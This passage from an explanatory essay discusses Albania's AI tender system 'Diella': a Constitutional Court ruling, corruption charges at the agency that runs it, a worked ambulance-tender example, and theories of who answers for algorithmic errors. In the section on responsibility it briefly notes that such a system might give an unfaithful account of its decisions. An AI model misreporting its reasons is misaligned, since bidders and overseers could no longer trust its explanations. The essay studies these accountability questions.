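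According to Albeu, he also promised that the process would be "manually auditable" and that losing bidders could check every page of it. This would safeguard some parts of a tender, since a bidder can redo a price calculation by hand or show that a supposedly missing document was there. But if a language model scores the quality of the bids, the bidder would need a counterfactual test, like those in the loan experiments, to check the model's stated reasons. The bidder would also need a body that can reverse the award, preferably before the government signs the contract.

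### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025. The decrees appointed Rama and his cabinet, and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The opposition argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, and given the prime minister new duties, without any basis in the constitution or the law.

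The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). It held that the disputed passages applied only to Rama and were not the general rules it reviews in this kind of case. It also held that the 39 members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. It therefore did not rule on the merits of their complaint.

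The judges called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it, according to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court held that a technological tool cannot create or transfer a public power. The body or official that legally holds the power remains accountable for what they do with AI and may not use the technology as an excuse. The court also wanted a clear legal basis for such systems, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

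Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the merits, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image and conflicted with the law on how the government is organised.

The majority's position rules out the defence that "Diella decided". It helps less when the person with the legal power merely confirms what the software recommends, or when somebody else decides in that person's name, as a judge found had happened with the American humanities grants.

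### The case against the heads of the agency

Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes the allegations, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. In August 2026 both officials faced charges, but prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors regard as a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times (2026).

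Nobody has shown that Diella itself was misused. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. In a *New York Times* story that Alfapress reprinted, Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, said the government had not interfered with the investigation.

The allegations matter to the claim that Diella would be incorruptible, because the people who run AKSHI control the software and could change its settings or data. The allegations are not evidence of how well Diella works.

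### A machine without relatives

Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and Diella's scripted reply to critics in parliament was that it had no relatives to favour. This argument is serious because favouritism needs an official with some discretion and a reason to misuse it. Software can apply the same published criteria to every bid, and bidders cannot form a personal relationship with it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* explains that e-Albania had already replaced many face-to-face meetings with officials, partly to reduce bribery.

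Software is also easier to test for favouritism than a person. An auditor can swap the names of two companies and have the software score their bids again, whereas an official who has seen the names cannot forget them. The test is worth running because language models can favour some applicants even without personal ties to them. In the loan experiments, for example, some models favoured applications written in a formal style.

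A hypothetical tender shows what such a test would miss. A health ministry wants 40 ambulances, and two firms, Alder and Birch, offer equally good ones. The software gives the cheapest bid 100 points and more expensive bids proportionally fewer, then deducts 20 points from any firm with a tax debt. Alder paid off its tax debt months ago, but its virtual file still lists the debt.

| | Alder | Birch |
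| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | €3.8 million | €4.4 million |
| Points for price | 100 | 86 |
| Deduction for tax debt | −20 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 86 |

Birch wins, and the ministry pays €600,000 more than it had to. With a correct file, Alder would have won by 14 points.

The mistake in this example is honest, but a corrupt official could get the same result on purpose by delaying the update to Alder's file. An official who knew about the recorded debt could also raise the deduction from 10 points to 20 before the tender opened, since any deduction above 14 gives Birch the contract. Swapping the firms' names would not expose either manipulation, and a losing bidder who checked every page by hand would find the arithmetic correct.

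Corruption could also move to steps that the software doesn't handle. The ministry could demand a feature that only Birch's ambulances have. After Birch wins, an inspector could accept cheaper vehicles than the contract requires, or a manager could approve extra payments. Birch could also frighten Alder into withdrawing. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

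A shared system also lets anyone who controls the scoring software rig every ministry's tenders, whereas a bribed officer in one ministry can rig only that ministry's. But investigators have fewer people to watch, and the software can record every change to a file or a deduction. That record would deter people at AKSHI only if an outside organisation kept it. The same organisation should also audit some tenders at random, because frightened losing bidders will not ask for a check.

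### The argument that nobody is responsible

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Fraud is the easier half of the question. If someone changes a deduction to help Birch, the police can arrest that person. Honest mistakes are harder, though the police rarely arrest human officials for those either. What Alder needs is somebody who has to explain the mistake, put it right and face some consequence for it. According to one argument, no such person exists:

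1. Accountability needs an actor who can answer for a decision and bear the consequences.
2. Software can do neither.
3. The people around the software neither control nor foresee each of its decisions.
4. So nobody is accountable for them.

The opening premise follows from Bovens's definition of accountability. But under that definition, the actor who must answer can be an organisation as well as an individual.

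The premise about software also holds, at least for systems like Diella. Like the loan models, Diella might give an unfaithful account of a decision, and it faces no punishment if it does. AKSHI can switch it off or retrain it, which may prevent further errors but does not give anyone a reason to be more careful. If software cannot be bribed because it has nothing to gain, a fine cannot deter it either. A parliament could give an AI system legal personality and a compensation fund, much as companies have, but people would have to supply the money, and the arrangement might shield those who had set the system up badly.

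The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for the premise about control in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither could predict, and it would then be unjust to blame them. One of his examples is a lift whose software learns from the traffic in an office building. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility could not close.

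Matthias identifies a real problem, but a government has more control over a tender system than he assumes the operator of a learning machine has. It can keep the software at one version, test it, and stop it from learning from live tenders. If it lets the system keep changing, someone can answer for that choice too.

People can also foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing each instance. Suppose officials check 1,000 company files before the launch and find 30 out of date. They can expect that some firm will lose points it should have kept, even though they cannot know that Alder will lose an ambulance contract. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that an official who did not foresee a particular wrong may still be responsible if they should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely.

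The argument therefore also depends on the premise that people answer only for decisions they could individually control or foresee. We do not accept this premise for human staff. A hospital that employs unqualified surgeons has to answer for an operation that goes wrong, even though it could not predict which one would.

Even reasonable testing will miss some errors, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for those. But Alder can still get an explanation and compensation from the ministry, since an organisation can owe both even if nobody behaved badly. Matthias's gap then means only that there is nobody to blame, which is a smaller problem than having nobody to turn to.

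Responsibility can also disappear because too many people have some control. Diella involves AKSHI, Rama's office, the procurement agency, the ministries that supply data, and two American technology companies. This is the problem of many hands, a term that Bovens took from Thompson. Thompson objected to putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and to blaming the whole group, which leaves each member with only a small share. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge each person's contribution, considering what they knew and how free they were to act otherwise. He also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same.

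Another danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated only that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. In a tender, the officer who signs the award would be in this position.

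### Who should answer for the ambulances?

Suppose Alder discovers the outdated file after the health ministry has signed with Birch. Mr Lund, a procurement officer who approved the award, could see the deduction but had no access to the tax register. The vendor had designed the software to copy tax records only once a year. The digital minister had chosen the software, made every ministry use it and set the deduction at 20 points. She had launched the system even though she had seen the test that found 30 outdated files in 1,000.

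| Who answers | What the rule deters | Whom it may treat unfairly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mr Lund, who signed | Approving awards without reading them | Mr Lund, who could not check the debt |
| The health ministry | Running tenders on unchecked data | The ministry, which had to use the software, and taxpayers, who bear the cost |
| The vendor | Selling software that lets files go out of date | The vendor, if the government asked for yearly updates |
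| The digital minister, who chose the system and its aims | Launching after a bad test, or setting deductions without good reason | The minister, if her officials had hidden the test results from her |

Blaming Mr Lund would give Alder a person to hold responsible, and officers elsewhere would read their files more carefully. But it might also teach them to agree with the software. If he had overruled it in Alder's favour, people could have suspected him of taking a bribe, especially in a country where so many people are related. Poland's clerks feared similar suspicion when they considered changing a result. Mr Lund would deserve blame if Alder had sent him proof of payment and he had ignored it.

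The health ministry is the most practical target for a claim. It signed the contract and has money, and Alder would not have to work out who in the government made the mistake. Under this rule, though, compensation comes out of public funds, so the people who caused the error may bear none of the cost. A ministry that cannot refuse the central software also has limited power to prevent another error.

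A vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once, which is a good reason to make it pay for defects. But a vendor often builds what the government ordered. In Medicare's pilot, for instance, the agency wrote the pay rule that rewards contractors for refusals. In Albania, making the vendor pay would largely mean making the state pay, because a state agency, AKSHI, developed Diella. Microsoft and OpenAI supplied the underlying technology, but they would not normally know what deduction a ministry had chosen for a tax debt.

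The digital minister is the only one of the four who both knew about the outdated files and could have protected every bidder, by delaying the launch, lowering the deduction or letting firms correct their files before bidding. Holding her responsible puts pressure on the person who can most easily prevent such errors. This rule is also the easiest to evade, because a minister can say that a committee made the choice or that officials assured her there were no problems. The two commissions on Robodebt disagreed about how far such assurances excuse a minister. Governments can reduce the problem by naming the responsible person before the launch and recording which test results that person received.

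These rules can work together. Alder should be able to claim from the ministry without proving that any individual was at fault. An audit office or court can then judge the individuals by what they knew and could have changed. On these facts, the digital minister would bear most of the blame and Mr Lund little or none, while the vendor's share would depend on its contract.

Albania has the beginnings of such an arrangement. Under the Constitutional Court's approach, whoever holds the legal power to award the contract would answer to a firm like Alder. The decrees that the opposition attacked also come close to naming the chooser in advance, since they make Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. But this responsibility may not cover individual awards. ABC Color reports that the government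 never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and Kristaqi thinks it should be a specific, named person.
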